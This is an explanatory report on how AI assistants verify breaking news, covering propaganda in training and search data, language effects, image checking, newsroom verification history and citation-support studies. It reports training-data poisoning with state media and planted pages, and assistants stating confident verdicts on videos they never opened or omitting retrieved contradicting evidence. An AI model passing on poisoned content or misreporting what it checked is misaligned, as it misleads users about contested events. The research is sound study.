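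Later tests found a much smaller effect. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues (2025) ran tests from Manchester and Bern, asking four assistants 13 questions repeatedly and collecting 416 answers. Only 5 per cent of the answers supported a false claim. Eight per cent cited a Pravda site, almost all in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The team criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions and for counting answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. Thirteen questions is a small set too, but Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, generated questions automatically for five models and also found much less propaganda than earlier small tests had suggested. It was especially rare in answers to ordinary questions about Ukraine.

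FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), a memo from a Washington think tank, reports that assistants cite propaganda favouring America's adversaries in most answers to questions about international conflicts. But FDD measured citations, and an assistant may cite a state outlet simply to report what that state claims. In the test by NPR and NewsGuard, assistants cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search engines linked to them.

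Deliberate pollution therefore seems to do little harm on subjects that many reporters have covered. It works best on narrow questions that no reliable source has addressed. Lawfare gives the example of a superyacht called "My Legacy", which President Zelenskyy of Ukraine supposedly bought with stolen aid. Someone who searches for the yacht by name will find mainly pages that spread the story. In the first hour after an explosion, reliable sources may not yet have addressed who did it, so the low rates for well-covered subjects offer little reassurance about breaking news.

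An assistant can also miss reliable reports that do exist. In the February 2026 test based on BBC stories, Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, GPT-5 in 0.2 per cent and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in none. Stanford HAI says these differences are almost certainly due to licensing and rules on copying web pages. Assistants can often find the same facts elsewhere, but not if only one newsroom has a reporter at the scene.

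### The language of the question

People in different countries ask about the same event in different languages, and the language affects both what the model has learned and what its search returns. Waight, Yang and colleagues examined the effect on training in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), a set of six studies. In a widely used open collection of training text, they found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that matched material coordinated by the Chinese state. These were 1.64 per cent of all the Chinese documents, but up to 24 per cent of those that mentioned political leaders or institutions.

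To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the team trained an open model further on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80 per cent of the time. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the team's summary in Good Authority, gives an example. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the model answered yes before the extra training and no afterwards.

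The team could not retrain commercial models, so it compared their answers in two languages. Nine people judged pairs of answers about China, and in 75 per cent of comparisons they found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government than the English one. Across 37 countries, answers in the local language favoured the government more where the media were less free. This last result is only a correlation, and the training experiment probably exaggerates the effect because recently added text has more influence on a model. Together, though, the studies are good evidence that state control of the media affects assistants' answers through their training data. The team repeated its analyses with newer models, including GPT-5.5, and found that the effect had persisted over several generations.

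These studies measured how favourable the answers were, not whether they were true. But governments are often parties to contested events, and a model that has learned mostly from one government's version may lean towards it when someone asks who fired a missile.

For NewsGuard's *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) asked 11 assistants about ten false pro-China claims, using two typical user questions per claim in English and two in Mandarin. The assistants repeated false information in 24 per cent of English answers and 33 per cent of Mandarin answers. The results also varied by subject.

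| Share of answers with false information | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| Claims about the West | 15% | 25% |

In one example, the testers asked Mistral's assistant whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. It found no credible evidence when asked in English, but in Mandarin it said yes and cited Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency.

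Asking in English helped only partly, because the assistants still repeated false claims about Taiwan more than twice as often as those about the West. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little local news from Taiwan, which leaves Chinese state media to dominate the results. This is another data void. ChatGPT, Gemini and Inflection's Pi did worse in English than in Mandarin. But each assistant gave only 20 answers per language, so differences between products may be due to chance. Meta AI's rise from 10 to 25 per cent, the widest gap in the test, amounts to three more false answers.

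### Pictures and video

After the raid on Caracas, photographs of armed guards leading Maduro across an airfield spread on social media. The capture was real, but the photographs were fake. EBU Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* describes how fact-checkers established this. They compared visual details and ran a watermark detector, which showed that some of the images were made with Google's AI tools. Even accurate news reports of the capture could not have settled whether the photographs were real.

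Text search works because the words in a question also appear on pages that answer it. With a video, the caption is often what is in doubt. A checker has to compare buildings, signs or terrain with maps and other pictures of the place to establish where someone filmed it, and look for earlier copies to establish when. A copy from last year proves that the video doesn't show today's attack, but failing to find one proves little. A model that can process images may describe a tower block on fire at night, but this description fits thousands of fires, and a search based on it will tend to return whichever fire is in the news.

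Something like this may have happened in Full Fact's trial with a video of a fire near Glasgow Central Station. Grok said it showed an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT said it matched footage of a fire on Corkidi Street in Tel Aviv that an Israeli outlet had posted in October 2024.

OpenAI objected that Full Fact's prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image and video files. The objection is fair if the trial is meant to test how well the models interpret pictures. An assistant that receives only a link may get the text of the post without the video, or nothing if the platform blocks access. Some of the errors look like guesses about a picture the model never received. When given a link to a fake image of a political rally in Wigan, Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the image as the back of a bus and ChatGPT identified it as a car boot sale.

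But users paste links too. If the assistants could not open the files, they should have reported that instead of giving a verdict. So if OpenAI's objection is correct, the assistants failed at writing the answer rather than at seeing the picture.

Full Fact's trial doesn't clearly show that newer models have solved the problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested, said that genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates was AI-generated. It also mistook a religious procession in Poland for a protest in Southampton. Full Fact listed the errors but not the number of correct answers, so its results can't show whether this model made fewer mistakes than the older ones.

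### Writing the answer

A model can produce "Corkidi Street" as easily as "somewhere in Tel Aviv". People tend to take a precise detail as a sign that someone has checked, because a person who names a street usually has. But in an assistant's answer, the detail may come from a source or may just be a plausible continuation of the sentence.

Search can make this overconfidence worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching made models more accurate on questions that had an answer, but less likely to decline questions that had none. Models declined far more often when the search results included evidence that the question had no answer. In the early hours of a contested event, few pages say that nobody knows yet, so the assistant finds plenty of related material and builds an answer from it.

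Assistants also often accept a false premise in the user's question, as they did with the altered questions about American and Canadian news. The wording also shapes the search, so asking why an invented event happened may retrieve the pages where it was invented. Assistants can resist a false premise when a rebuttal is available. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six assistants why Ukraine had bombed it, and all six rejected the premise.

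Meta AI did less well with a claim that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI said it had found no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Huo quotes Wack, who doubts whether a warning helps much after so many lines repeating the falsehood.

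The same question can also produce different answers, partly because models choose words with some randomness. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions in separate sessions, whether an answer supported the false claim varied in 3 to 4 per cent of comparisons for ChatGPT-4o, Copilot and Grok-2, and in 17 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An earlier study of Perplexity, Bard and Bing Chat had found inconsistency of up to 53 per cent, so assistants may have become more consistent, although the questions differed. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* lists further causes, including the user's location, subscription and earlier conversation, and any reporting published since the last attempt. Two people can therefore have genuine screenshots of the same assistant giving opposite answers.

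### What a better model can fix

Better models are most likely to help when the assistant already has the evidence. A stronger model should be better at noticing that a question contains a false premise, that a startling claim rests on a single unknown site, or that a street sign in a video is in English. Even on these tasks, the 2026 evidence is mixed. Assistants now search more often and can reject many published falsehoods, but in October 2026 Guerra and colleagues found that assistants gave few warnings about planted pages, with no large differences between those from three companies.

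Better reasoning helps much less when the evidence is missing. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* found that models relying on memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1, and that reasoning added just 0.06. The researchers concluded that access to high-quality, curated evidence mattered more than a smarter model. In the first hours of an event, there may be little evidence for a provider to curate or buy.

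Providers can, however, pay to run a search for every question that might concern current events, and pay newsrooms for access to their reporting, including in languages where state media dominate the free web. They can also disclose whether the assistant searched and whether it opened the video. A more capable model would not have made Perplexity's routing system spend more on the Maduro question or told users that the system had spent less.

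A company's promise to use reliable sources is harder to assess when it doesn't name them. Mistral told NewsGuard that its assistant relies on vetted websites and blocks untrustworthy ones, but its statement did not name the sites. Someone who received the answer about the Taiwanese petition therefore could not tell whether Mistral had approved Xinhua as a source or its filter had failed.

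## What have journalists learned about verifying breaking news?

Reporters often have to decide what to publish before the evidence is complete, and newsrooms have spent a century writing rules for these decisions. They wrote several of the rules after particular embarrassments. Other rules failed when reporters needed them most, and those failures help show which rules are worth requiring of an AI assistant.

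### Checking before publication

In 1913 the New York *World* set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play, which handled complaints and tracked which reporters made errors. It did little to stop errors from reaching print. *Here's How the First Fact-Checkers Were Able to Do Their Jobs* (Fabry, 2017) describes how Time magazine went further by hiring people to check articles before publication. Nancy Ford, the first of them, started in 1923. She phoned the New York Public Library for "almost anything" and was free to challenge the writers.

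By 1927 Time's checkers were putting a dot over every word they had confirmed. A red dot meant the fact came from an authoritative reference book, and a black dot meant it came from a newspaper. Green was for words that nobody could check or that the checker had accepted on the writer's authority. Anyone looking at the page could see how well each word was supported. In the early 1940s Patricia Divver, who ran the department, also taught her staff to ask whether the facts made sense together.

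The New Yorker began rigorous fact-checking in 1927, after it published a badly inaccurate profile of the poet Edna St. Vincent Millay. *Fact-Checking at The New Yorker*, a 2002 lecture by Canby, explains how the department he ran checks an article. Checkers reread the writer's documents and notes, then phone the people in the story, because notes can be wrong too. He and a colleague once spent two months checking excerpts from a book about the Vietnam War and found nothing to change. Even so, he calls mistakes "inevitable and constant".

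By the 1980s Time's staff were checking about 2.5 million words a year and recording about 250 errors, or one per 10,000 words. That is a good record, even though it includes only the errors somebody noticed, but it required a large staff and days of work on each issue. Many publishers decided that this cost too much. Newsweek dropped its checkers in the 1990s, and by 2012 magazines regarded a checking department as a luxury, according to Poynter (2012).

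### Who counts as a source

News agencies send reports to other newsrooms within minutes, so they can't check every word in this way and instead rely on rules about sources. *The Associated Press Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024) allows information from an anonymous source only if it is vital, can't be obtained any other way, and comes from someone reliable who is in a position to have direct knowledge. A manager must know who the source is. Reporters normally need a second source and should hold the story while they look for one. In the 2006 edition, AP also told reporters to ask anonymous sources how they knew.

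If another news organisation has published something from an anonymous source, AP reporters must try to get it on the record or at least confirm it themselves. Reuters' *Standards & Values* says that a Reuters journalist or camera that witnessed an event is generally the best source on it. Reuters forbids reporters to write "sources" when they have only one, and tells them to try to disprove their stories as well as prove them.

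BBC guidance released through the Leveson Inquiry, a British public inquiry into the press, sets a basic rule of two independent sources. The BBC's *Sourcing Text and Pictures* says that a Reuters correspondent may also be the freelance reporter the BBC uses in the same place, so two reports may come from one person. The BBC's *Breaking News* lets editors rely on Britain's domestic news agency alone for some stories, but advises caution about details such as a death toll until the BBC has made its own calls.

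Many people associate the habit of seeking two sources with Watergate, the scandal that began with a 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's offices and ended with President Nixon's resignation. Checkology's *Watergate and "Woodstein"* describes an "unwritten rule" that the Washington Post reporters Bob Woodward and Carl Bernstein wanted at least two sources for any allegation of a crime, though this did not prevent their best-known error.

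On 25 October 1972 the Washington Post reported that Hugh Sloan, the former treasurer of Nixon's re-election campaign, had told a grand jury that the president's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, had access to a secret fund. Sloan had not told the grand jury this. Perry's *Watergate Case Study* shows how weak the confirmations were. Sloan had only hinted at Haldeman's role. An FBI agent confirmed the name as "John Haldeman", though Haldeman went by Bob. A Justice Department lawyer agreed to stay silent on the line if the story was right and hang up if it was wrong, but later said that the reporter Carl Bernstein had mixed up the signals.

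Haldeman was involved with the fund, so the sources may well have been confirming something true. But the Post had printed a more specific claim about what one man had said under oath, and nobody had clearly confirmed it. Counting sources helps only if the reporter has asked each of them about the exact claim that will appear in print.

Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel, two American journalists, tried to state the principle behind such rules in their book *The Elements of Journalism*. An extract in Nieman Reports' *Principle No. 3* gives their account of a "discipline of verification". They argue that objectivity originally meant a consistent, open way of testing information, which journalists needed because they all have biases. In their words, "the method is objective, not the journalist". They list five rules:

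- add nothing that was not there
- do not deceive the audience
- be open about methods and motives
- rely on your own original reporting
- be humble about what you know

Kovach and Rosenstiel distinguish this method from the neutral tone of most news writing. A reporter or an AI assistant can use that tone without having checked anything.

### How to check one video

Smartphones gave newsrooms a lot of evidence from strangers. The *Verification Handbook*, which the European Journalism Centre published in 2014, collected the methods journalists had developed for checking it. A video of a burning building that someone sees an hour after an explosion can illustrate these methods.

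To find the original upload of a video, the checker starts by assuming that the clip is a copy. Browne's *Verifying Video* recommends searching for place names and other keywords from the caption, translated if necessary, and sorting the results by upload date. Searching with a still from the video may also turn up earlier copies. Even official bodies use copies without knowing it. When the US Senate Intelligence Committee released 13 videos of the 2013 chemical attack on Ghouta, in Syria, several came from a channel that republished other people's footage, and a journalist at the news agency Storyful had to find the originals.

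Next, the checker looks at the uploader's account history. An account that normally posts from the same city in the local dialect is more plausible than one that collects explosion videos from around the world. The checker then contacts the uploader to ask where they were standing, what they could see and what they filmed with. Wardle says in *Verifying User-Generated Content* that direct questions often lead people to admit they did not film the clip.

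Journalists can check where footage was filmed by comparing a tower, a shop sign or the line of a hill with satellite pictures and street photographs. In February 2013 a YouTube user posted footage of a march past a university building in Port Said, Egypt. The streets were too dense to recognise on an ordinary map, but volunteers had labelled the building on Wikimapia, a map anyone can edit, and the label confirmed the location.

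Browne and Wardle both consider the date of footage one of the hardest things to establish. Weather records help but are not enough alone. DW's *Video verification step by step* explains that journalists can also compare shadows with the position of the sun. A platform's date can mislead. Videos of the Ghouta attack went online early on 21 August, but YouTube dated them 20 August because it used Pacific time. Russia's Foreign Ministry took the earlier date as grounds for doubting the videos.

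**Corroboration.** Browne argues that one piece of evidence is never enough and that checkers should start by assuming the video is false. If it shows a large fire, other people nearby will probably have filmed it from other angles, and the fire service may have a record of the call. If the clip still looks odd, the checker can go through it frame by frame. This exposed a famous hoax video of an eagle seeming to snatch a baby in a Montreal park, because the bird's shadow was missing from some frames.

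Checkers should preserve a clip as soon as they find it, because the uploader or the platform may delete it. They save the file and the page around it, and record the address and the time. They can also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, set standards for this work in the *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020, final edition 2022). They wrote it for investigators whose evidence may end up in court, where lawyers must usually show that a video is authentic and who has handled it.

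These checks rarely all succeed, so Storyful labels the source, date and location separately, according to Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*. First Draft's *Visual Verification Guide* (2017) grades each check in traffic-light colours. For the burning building, a verifier might be certain of the place, consider the date likely and not know the cause, and a single verdict of "real" would hide those differences.

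Some videos can't be verified with this method. Bellingcat's *Advanced Guide on Verifying Video Content* (2017) warns that it may be nearly impossible to verify a clip without the original file. These guides also predate easily made AI-generated video. Software can now show a fire on a real street where none happened, so matching a video to a map is weaker evidence than it was in 2014, and the uploader's account and other people's footage matter more.

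Bellingcat, an investigative group founded by the British blogger Eliot Higgins, became known for this kind of work after a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Its investigators collected pictures local people had posted of a Buk missile launcher on the road that day, and worked out where each was taken. By comparing dents and markings, they matched the launcher to one filmed in a Russian military convoy a few weeks earlier. That November, they published their conclusion that it came from Russia's 53rd Anti-Aircraft Missile Brigade. In 2018 an official investigation led by the Netherlands, which had much more evidence, reached the same conclusion.

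People who were nowhere near the crash got the answer right from public material and showed each step so that others could check it. But it took them four months, and they relied on pictures taken by witnesses.

Broadcasters were slower to explain their checks to audiences. Wardle cites two studies of BBC and Al Jazeera Arabic output which found that staff considered the checks essential but rarely told the audience the results. In 2023 the BBC brought about 60 journalists together as BBC Verify, partly to show viewers how it establishes what a video depicts.

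### Boston, and three sources that were wrong

Two bombs killed three people at the finish of the Boston Marathon on 15 April 2013. Two days later CNN wrongly reported that police had arrested a suspect, and AP, Fox News and The Boston Globe published similar reports. The FBI denied the story that afternoon and asked journalists to check with official channels before reporting. CNN defended its report by saying it had "three credible sources" at local and federal levels.

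Amateurs and newspapers also accused the wrong people. Reddit users searched crowd photographs for men with backpacks. On 18 April the New York Post put two innocent spectators on its front page under the headline "Bag Men". That night, thousands of people on Reddit and Twitter named a missing university student as a suspect, many claiming that police had said his name over the radio. Alexis Madrigal of The Atlantic looked for the broadcast and found no evidence of it. The student had nothing to do with the attack, and searchers found his body in a river a few days later.

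Reddit apologised for what its general manager called "online witch hunts". The two men pictured on the New York Post's front page sued the paper, which settled. According to The Washington Post, the FBI had released pictures of the real suspects partly to protect people who were being wrongly accused.

CNN apparently had three sources, one more than a two-source rule requires. Goldman's method of multiplying odds shows how much weaker such a rule is when the sources are not independent. Suppose a rumour of an arrest has a 20 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4, and a source is four times as likely to report an arrest if there has been one than if there has not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by four, while a report that only repeats another leaves them unchanged.

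| Reports received | Chance if the sources are independent | Chance if all repeat one original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| One | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 50% |
| Three | 94% | 50% |

Reporters often don't know whether their sources are independent. Suppose an arrest has a 20 per cent chance of being real before anyone reports it, each source would report 80 per cent of real arrests and 20 per cent of false ones, and there is an even chance that all three sources are repeating one original. One report raises the probability to 50 per cent, and three matching reports raise it to only about 61 per cent. The extra reports add little because three independent sources would all report a false arrest less than 1 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), while three sources repeating one original would do so 20 per cent of the time. When a false story has three sources, they have therefore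 probably all heard it from the same place.

Outsiders can't tell whether this happened to CNN, but officials in different agencies can easily hear the same rumour in the same command post, and each may sincerely pass it on. So AP's old instruction to ask how a source knows is more useful than counting sources. Two officials who each saw a man in handcuffs are independent enough, but two who heard about him at a briefing should be counted as one source.

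### The al-Ahli hospital explosion

On 17 October 2023, ten days into the war between Israel and Hamas, an explosion at al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City killed many people. Nieman Lab's *The New York Times offers a limited mea culpa* (2023) reconstructs how the Times's home page changed that afternoon, New York time.

| Time | What The New York Times published |
|---|---|
| 1:36 p.m. | Live blog reports an Israeli strike, citing Gaza's health ministry |
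| 1:39 p.m. | Live blog adds that Israel's military is checking |
| 2:09 p.m. | Home page headline: "Israeli Strike Kills Hundreds in Hospital, Palestinian Officials Say" |
| 3:44 p.m. | Home page adds that Israel urges caution |
| 4:01 p.m. | Headline drops "Israeli" and gives Israel's claim that a Palestinian rocket misfired |
| 4:28 p.m. | Headline changes "strike" to "blast", and a second one reports that each side blames the other |

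The Times knew within three minutes that Israel was still looking into the report, but took two hours to say so at the top of its home page. Most readers see only the headline or the alert. On 23 October the paper acknowledged in an editors' note that its early coverage had "relied too heavily on claims by Hamas" and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them. It added that editors were reviewing their procedures for the biggest breaking stories, including when to use the largest headlines.

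The Times had attributed the claim to Palestinian officials from the start, and they had said what it reported. But the officials belonged to one side of a war, and the paper had no independent evidence of who was responsible. Putting the claim first, in the largest type, made it look better established than it was.

Independent analysts have since mostly favoured the misfired rocket explanation, although the evidence has not fully settled the matter. BBC Verify was more cautious in its first analysis. It asked weapons experts at 20 organisations, got an assessment from six, and reported that the findings were inconclusive. Pompilio and Wittes (2023), in *Governments and International Organizations Leave the Record Uncorrected*, judged that governments and international bodies had done far worse than the Times.

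### Do these routines mainly protect journalists?

In *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual* (1972), based on her observation of newsrooms, the sociologist Gaye Tuchman argued that journalists follow certain routines largely to defend themselves against criticism, libel suits and reprimands from their editors. They quote both sides, put contentious words in quotation marks and cite supporting facts. She compared them to a peasant who wears garlic to keep evil spirits away. She called these routines rituals because she thought they had little to do with their stated purpose of finding out what is true.

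Her strongest example is attribution. If a senator makes a false claim, a reporter who writes "the senator said" has published a true sentence. That protects the reporter without telling readers whether the claim is true. Quoting the other side adds protection, but leaves readers with two claims and no way to choose between them.

Later research partly supports her. Ivor Shapiro and colleagues interviewed Canadian newspaper journalists for *Verification as a Strategic Ritual* (2013) and found that the journalists took great care over names and other small, easily checked facts. They were less strict about broader claims, unless the claims might be defamatory.

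A routine can catch errors even when people follow it only to protect themselves. The New Yorker's phone calls reduce the risk of a lawsuit, and they also give people in a story a chance to point out mistakes. Canby compares the calls to "controlled explosions", which are better before publication than after.

Tuchman's criticism therefore applies to some routines much more than others. Phoning a witness, looking for an earlier copy of a video or asking how an official knows can produce evidence that stops the story. Adding "officials say" can't, because the phrase is accurate whether or not the officials are right. Many of an assistant's habits have the same weakness. A remark that details are still emerging, or a row of links that nobody has compared, protects the provider from complaints but doesn't make a false verdict less likely.

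### What an assistant can take over

An assistant can do some of this work faster than a newsroom. It can read reports in Persian, Hebrew and Arabic within a minute, which few reporters can do. It can also search for earlier copies of a claim, notice that forty articles all lead back to one agency report, and set out where two accounts differ. This would help a great deal with identifying shared sources, since reporters on deadline seldom have time to trace them. But most published tests of assistants measure correct answers and show little about how well assistants trace a claim to its origin.

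Professional checkers already use software for parts of the job. Milner, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification*, describe a tool from the University of Sheffield and the news agency AFP. It compares text and pictures with databases of known fakes, warns about websites with a poor record, and suggests which tools to use on an image, but leaves the verdict to the user. It is part of a browser extension with more than 140,000 users. In a survey of 72 people at a fact-checking conference, the tool scored 3.56 out of 5 for satisfaction, so they found it fairly useful, but the survey did not measure its accuracy. The tool's components vary widely in performance, and the one that identifies propaganda techniques scored only about 0.24 on a common accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

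Other parts of the work need someone at the scene or on the phone. AI systems can place calls and send messages, but an assistant asked about a video doesn't normally contact the person who filmed it, and a frightened witness may not want to talk to an AI. An assistant also can't stand outside a hospital and count ambulances.

Protecting a source is harder still. An official who reveals that the army hit a school may lose their job or go to prison, so they need a promise of secrecy from someone who can keep it. At AP the reporter and the manager both have to keep the name secret, and at Reuters the promise binds the whole organisation. Reporters have gone to jail rather than break such promises. An assistant can't choose to do that, and the company that runs it may have stored the conversation, which a court can order the company to hand over.

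Nieman Reports' *The Elements of Journalism*, a review of Kovach and Rosenstiel's book, describes a young television employee who had to find out, minutes before a live report, when a defendant would have been eligible for parole. She made some calls and gave the local newspaper as her source. The correspondent told her to phone court officials who knew the case directly. An AI assistant usually relies on news reports too, which is often good enough, provided a reporter has checked with the court. If no reporter has, the assistant can find more copies of the story but can't phone the court itself.

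## What must an assistant show about its sources?

When Bellingcat traced the missile launcher that shot down flight MH17, it published the pictures and explained how it had placed each one on a map. A reader who distrusted Bellingcat could repeat the steps. An AI assistant should meet this standard too, because it rarely has evidence of its own and instead passes on what other people have found. A reader who can't trace an answer back to those people has only the assistant's word for it.

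To repeat a check, a reader needs to know:

- which pages the assistant cites
- whether each page supports the sentence beside it
- where those pages got their information
- what else the assistant found and left out

Most assistants now list the pages they cite. Readers usually have to work out the rest for themselves.

### Which pages it cites

In March 2025, AI search tools could not even list their sources reliably. The Tow Center gave eight of them excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools got more than 60 per cent of the answers wrong, and some invented links. Companies have since replaced those models, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

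A longer list of sources doesn't make an answer more likely to be right. In a February 2026 test based on BBC stories, Suzgun and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often a model cited sources and how accurate it was. GPT-5 cited sources in 98 per cent of its answers but ranked fifth of the six models for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited them least often and ranked third.

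The quality of the cited pages matters more. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Perplexity and Qwen Chat on 100 claims from fact-checking articles. It checked the cited sites against a ratings database, Media Bias/Fact Check, and left out unrated sites. Between 71 per cent (GPT-5) and 86 per cent (Perplexity) of the rated sources were credible, and about 1 to 2 per cent had low credibility. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited so many pages, 14 and 20 per conversation on average, that about one conversation in seven included a disinformation site.

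A site's name may not reveal who runs it. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) describes a NewsGuard test of 168 answers about elections from seven assistants. Nearly half the answers cited at least one partisan site that resembled a local newspaper, and only one identified such a site as partisan. An assistant that cites an unfamiliar publication should therefore tell the reader who owns or funds it.

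*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for the Association of Online Publishers. When people completely trusted the cited source, more than 90 per cent trusted the AI answer, compared with about 10 per cent when they completely distrusted it. The association represents publishers, who benefit from this finding. If the finding is right, a respected name beside a sentence makes readers believe the sentence even when the cited page doesn't support it.

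### Whether the page supports the sentence

The largest recent measurement of citation support covers Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries at the top of its search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), a study from Washington University in St. Louis, collected 7,583 overviews from 55,393 trending searches run in March and April 2026. A language model split the overviews into separate claims and compared 98,020 of those claims with the text of the pages that each overview cited.

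| What the cited pages contained | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Direct support | 84.6% |
| Support in broader or vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| No mention of the claim | 7.0% |
| A contradiction of the claim | 2.7% |
| Conflicting information | 1.4% |

About one claim in nine lacked support, and only 42 per cent of the overviews had support for every claim. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although according to its own sources the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

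The true share of claims without support may be lower than 11.0 per cent. The researchers did not read the social media and video pages that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3 per cent. Weather pages had also changed by the time the researchers fetched them, so accurate forecasts looked unsupported. The automated checker seems sound, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of the 100 judgments they examined.

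Xu and colleagues found support for 95 per cent of claims about health, but another study of the same product got a much worse result. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which examined whether citations make Google's medical answers more dependable, found that the cited text supported only 47.1 per cent of the directly cited statements that its software could check. Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation.

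The two teams used different questions and software. Xu and colleagues also accepted support from any page that the overview cited, while the medical study compared each statement with the text cited for it. The medical study's stricter comparison is more useful to someone repeating the check, because they will open the link beside the sentence and may give up if the fact isn't there.

Vykopal and colleagues measured both support and credibility. The last column counts only support from sites with a good rating.

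| Assistant | Claims that cited pages support | Claims that credible pages support |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 77% |
| Qwen Chat | 74% | 72% |

An answer can be fully supported by its citations and still be wrong, if it accurately repeats a false page. Qwen Chat rarely cited unreliable sites, but when it did, about 60 per cent of the factual statements in the answer rested on them. Quoting the source word for word does not help much either. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) acknowledged that a model can still pick a quotation that misrepresents the evidence as a whole.

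### Where the pages got their information

Three links may lead to a single source, which is why reporters ask how each source knows what it claims. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) checked for this problem in 256 answers from Yuanbao, an assistant made by the Chinese company Tencent. Every answer was correct, but 33 per cent cited pages that did not provide independent support. These answers would have received full marks on a test of accuracy, and might also have received them on a test of whether the cited pages supported the claims.

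Such copying is common in news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) examined 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that at least 19 per cent closely matched an article from another outlet. Most of the matches they labelled came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

The researchers then gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by one or more invented news reports. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, accepted 21 per cent of the claims after one report and 90 per cent after three identical reprints. When a note explained that all three came from one story, it still accepted 82 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76 per cent of the claims without the note and none with it. Some models can therefore discount copies when told which reports are copies.

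Finding the copies is harder. The team's software matched 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 200 articles that an AI model had reworded. A second method, which checked whether a later report added any new names, caught most AI rewrites but only 17 per cent of the articles that journalists had derived from the same source. An assistant will often have to look instead for the sources an article mentions, such as an agency report or official statement.

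A cited source may have no reporting behind it. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection program flagged about 16 per cent of the cited sources as AI-generated. A flagged page may be accurate, and the detector may be wrong about it, but an assistant shouldn't treat the page as a witness's account unless it leads back to one.

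### What it found and left out

Checking every link in an answer may not reveal that the assistant also found a credible denial and left it out. Zhao and colleagues found that in 12.5 per cent of the Yuanbao answers, the assistant had retrieved conflicting evidence and failed to mention it. Only a third of the answers passed all their tests for independent sources and fair treatment of disagreement.

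Outsiders can rarely see which sources an assistant read but did not cite. Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, studied about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025. Perplexity's models typically visited about ten relevant pages and cited three or four. OpenAI's logs seemed to show that its models cited nearly everything they read, but 7 per cent of their citations pointed to pages missing from the logs. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had probably trimmed the logs before releasing them.

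Strauss and colleagues were mainly concerned that publishers were not getting credit for their work. They recommend that companies release a standard trace of each search, covering the query, the pages retrieved and the pages cited, and they say the software to do this already exists. Such a trace would also help readers of a disputed verdict find any retrieved page that contradicts the answer, which most of them need more than extra pages that support it.

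Training can improve how assistants use evidence. Zhao and colleagues rewarded a small model for using evidence well, but not for answering correctly. The share of answers that had independent support and did not overlook a conflict rose from 19 to 40 per cent, as judged by another AI model. The researchers kept the retrieved pages the same, so the training changed only how the model wrote its answers.

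### Why curated evidence helped most

The Stanford finding that curated evidence matters more than a smarter model comes from *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025). In it, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or answer that they did not have enough information.

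The main score, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1. For each rating, let P be the share of the model's uses of that rating that were right, and R the share of claims with that rating that the model identified. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

and macro F1 is the average across the six ratings. This stops a model from scoring well by learning only the most common rating.

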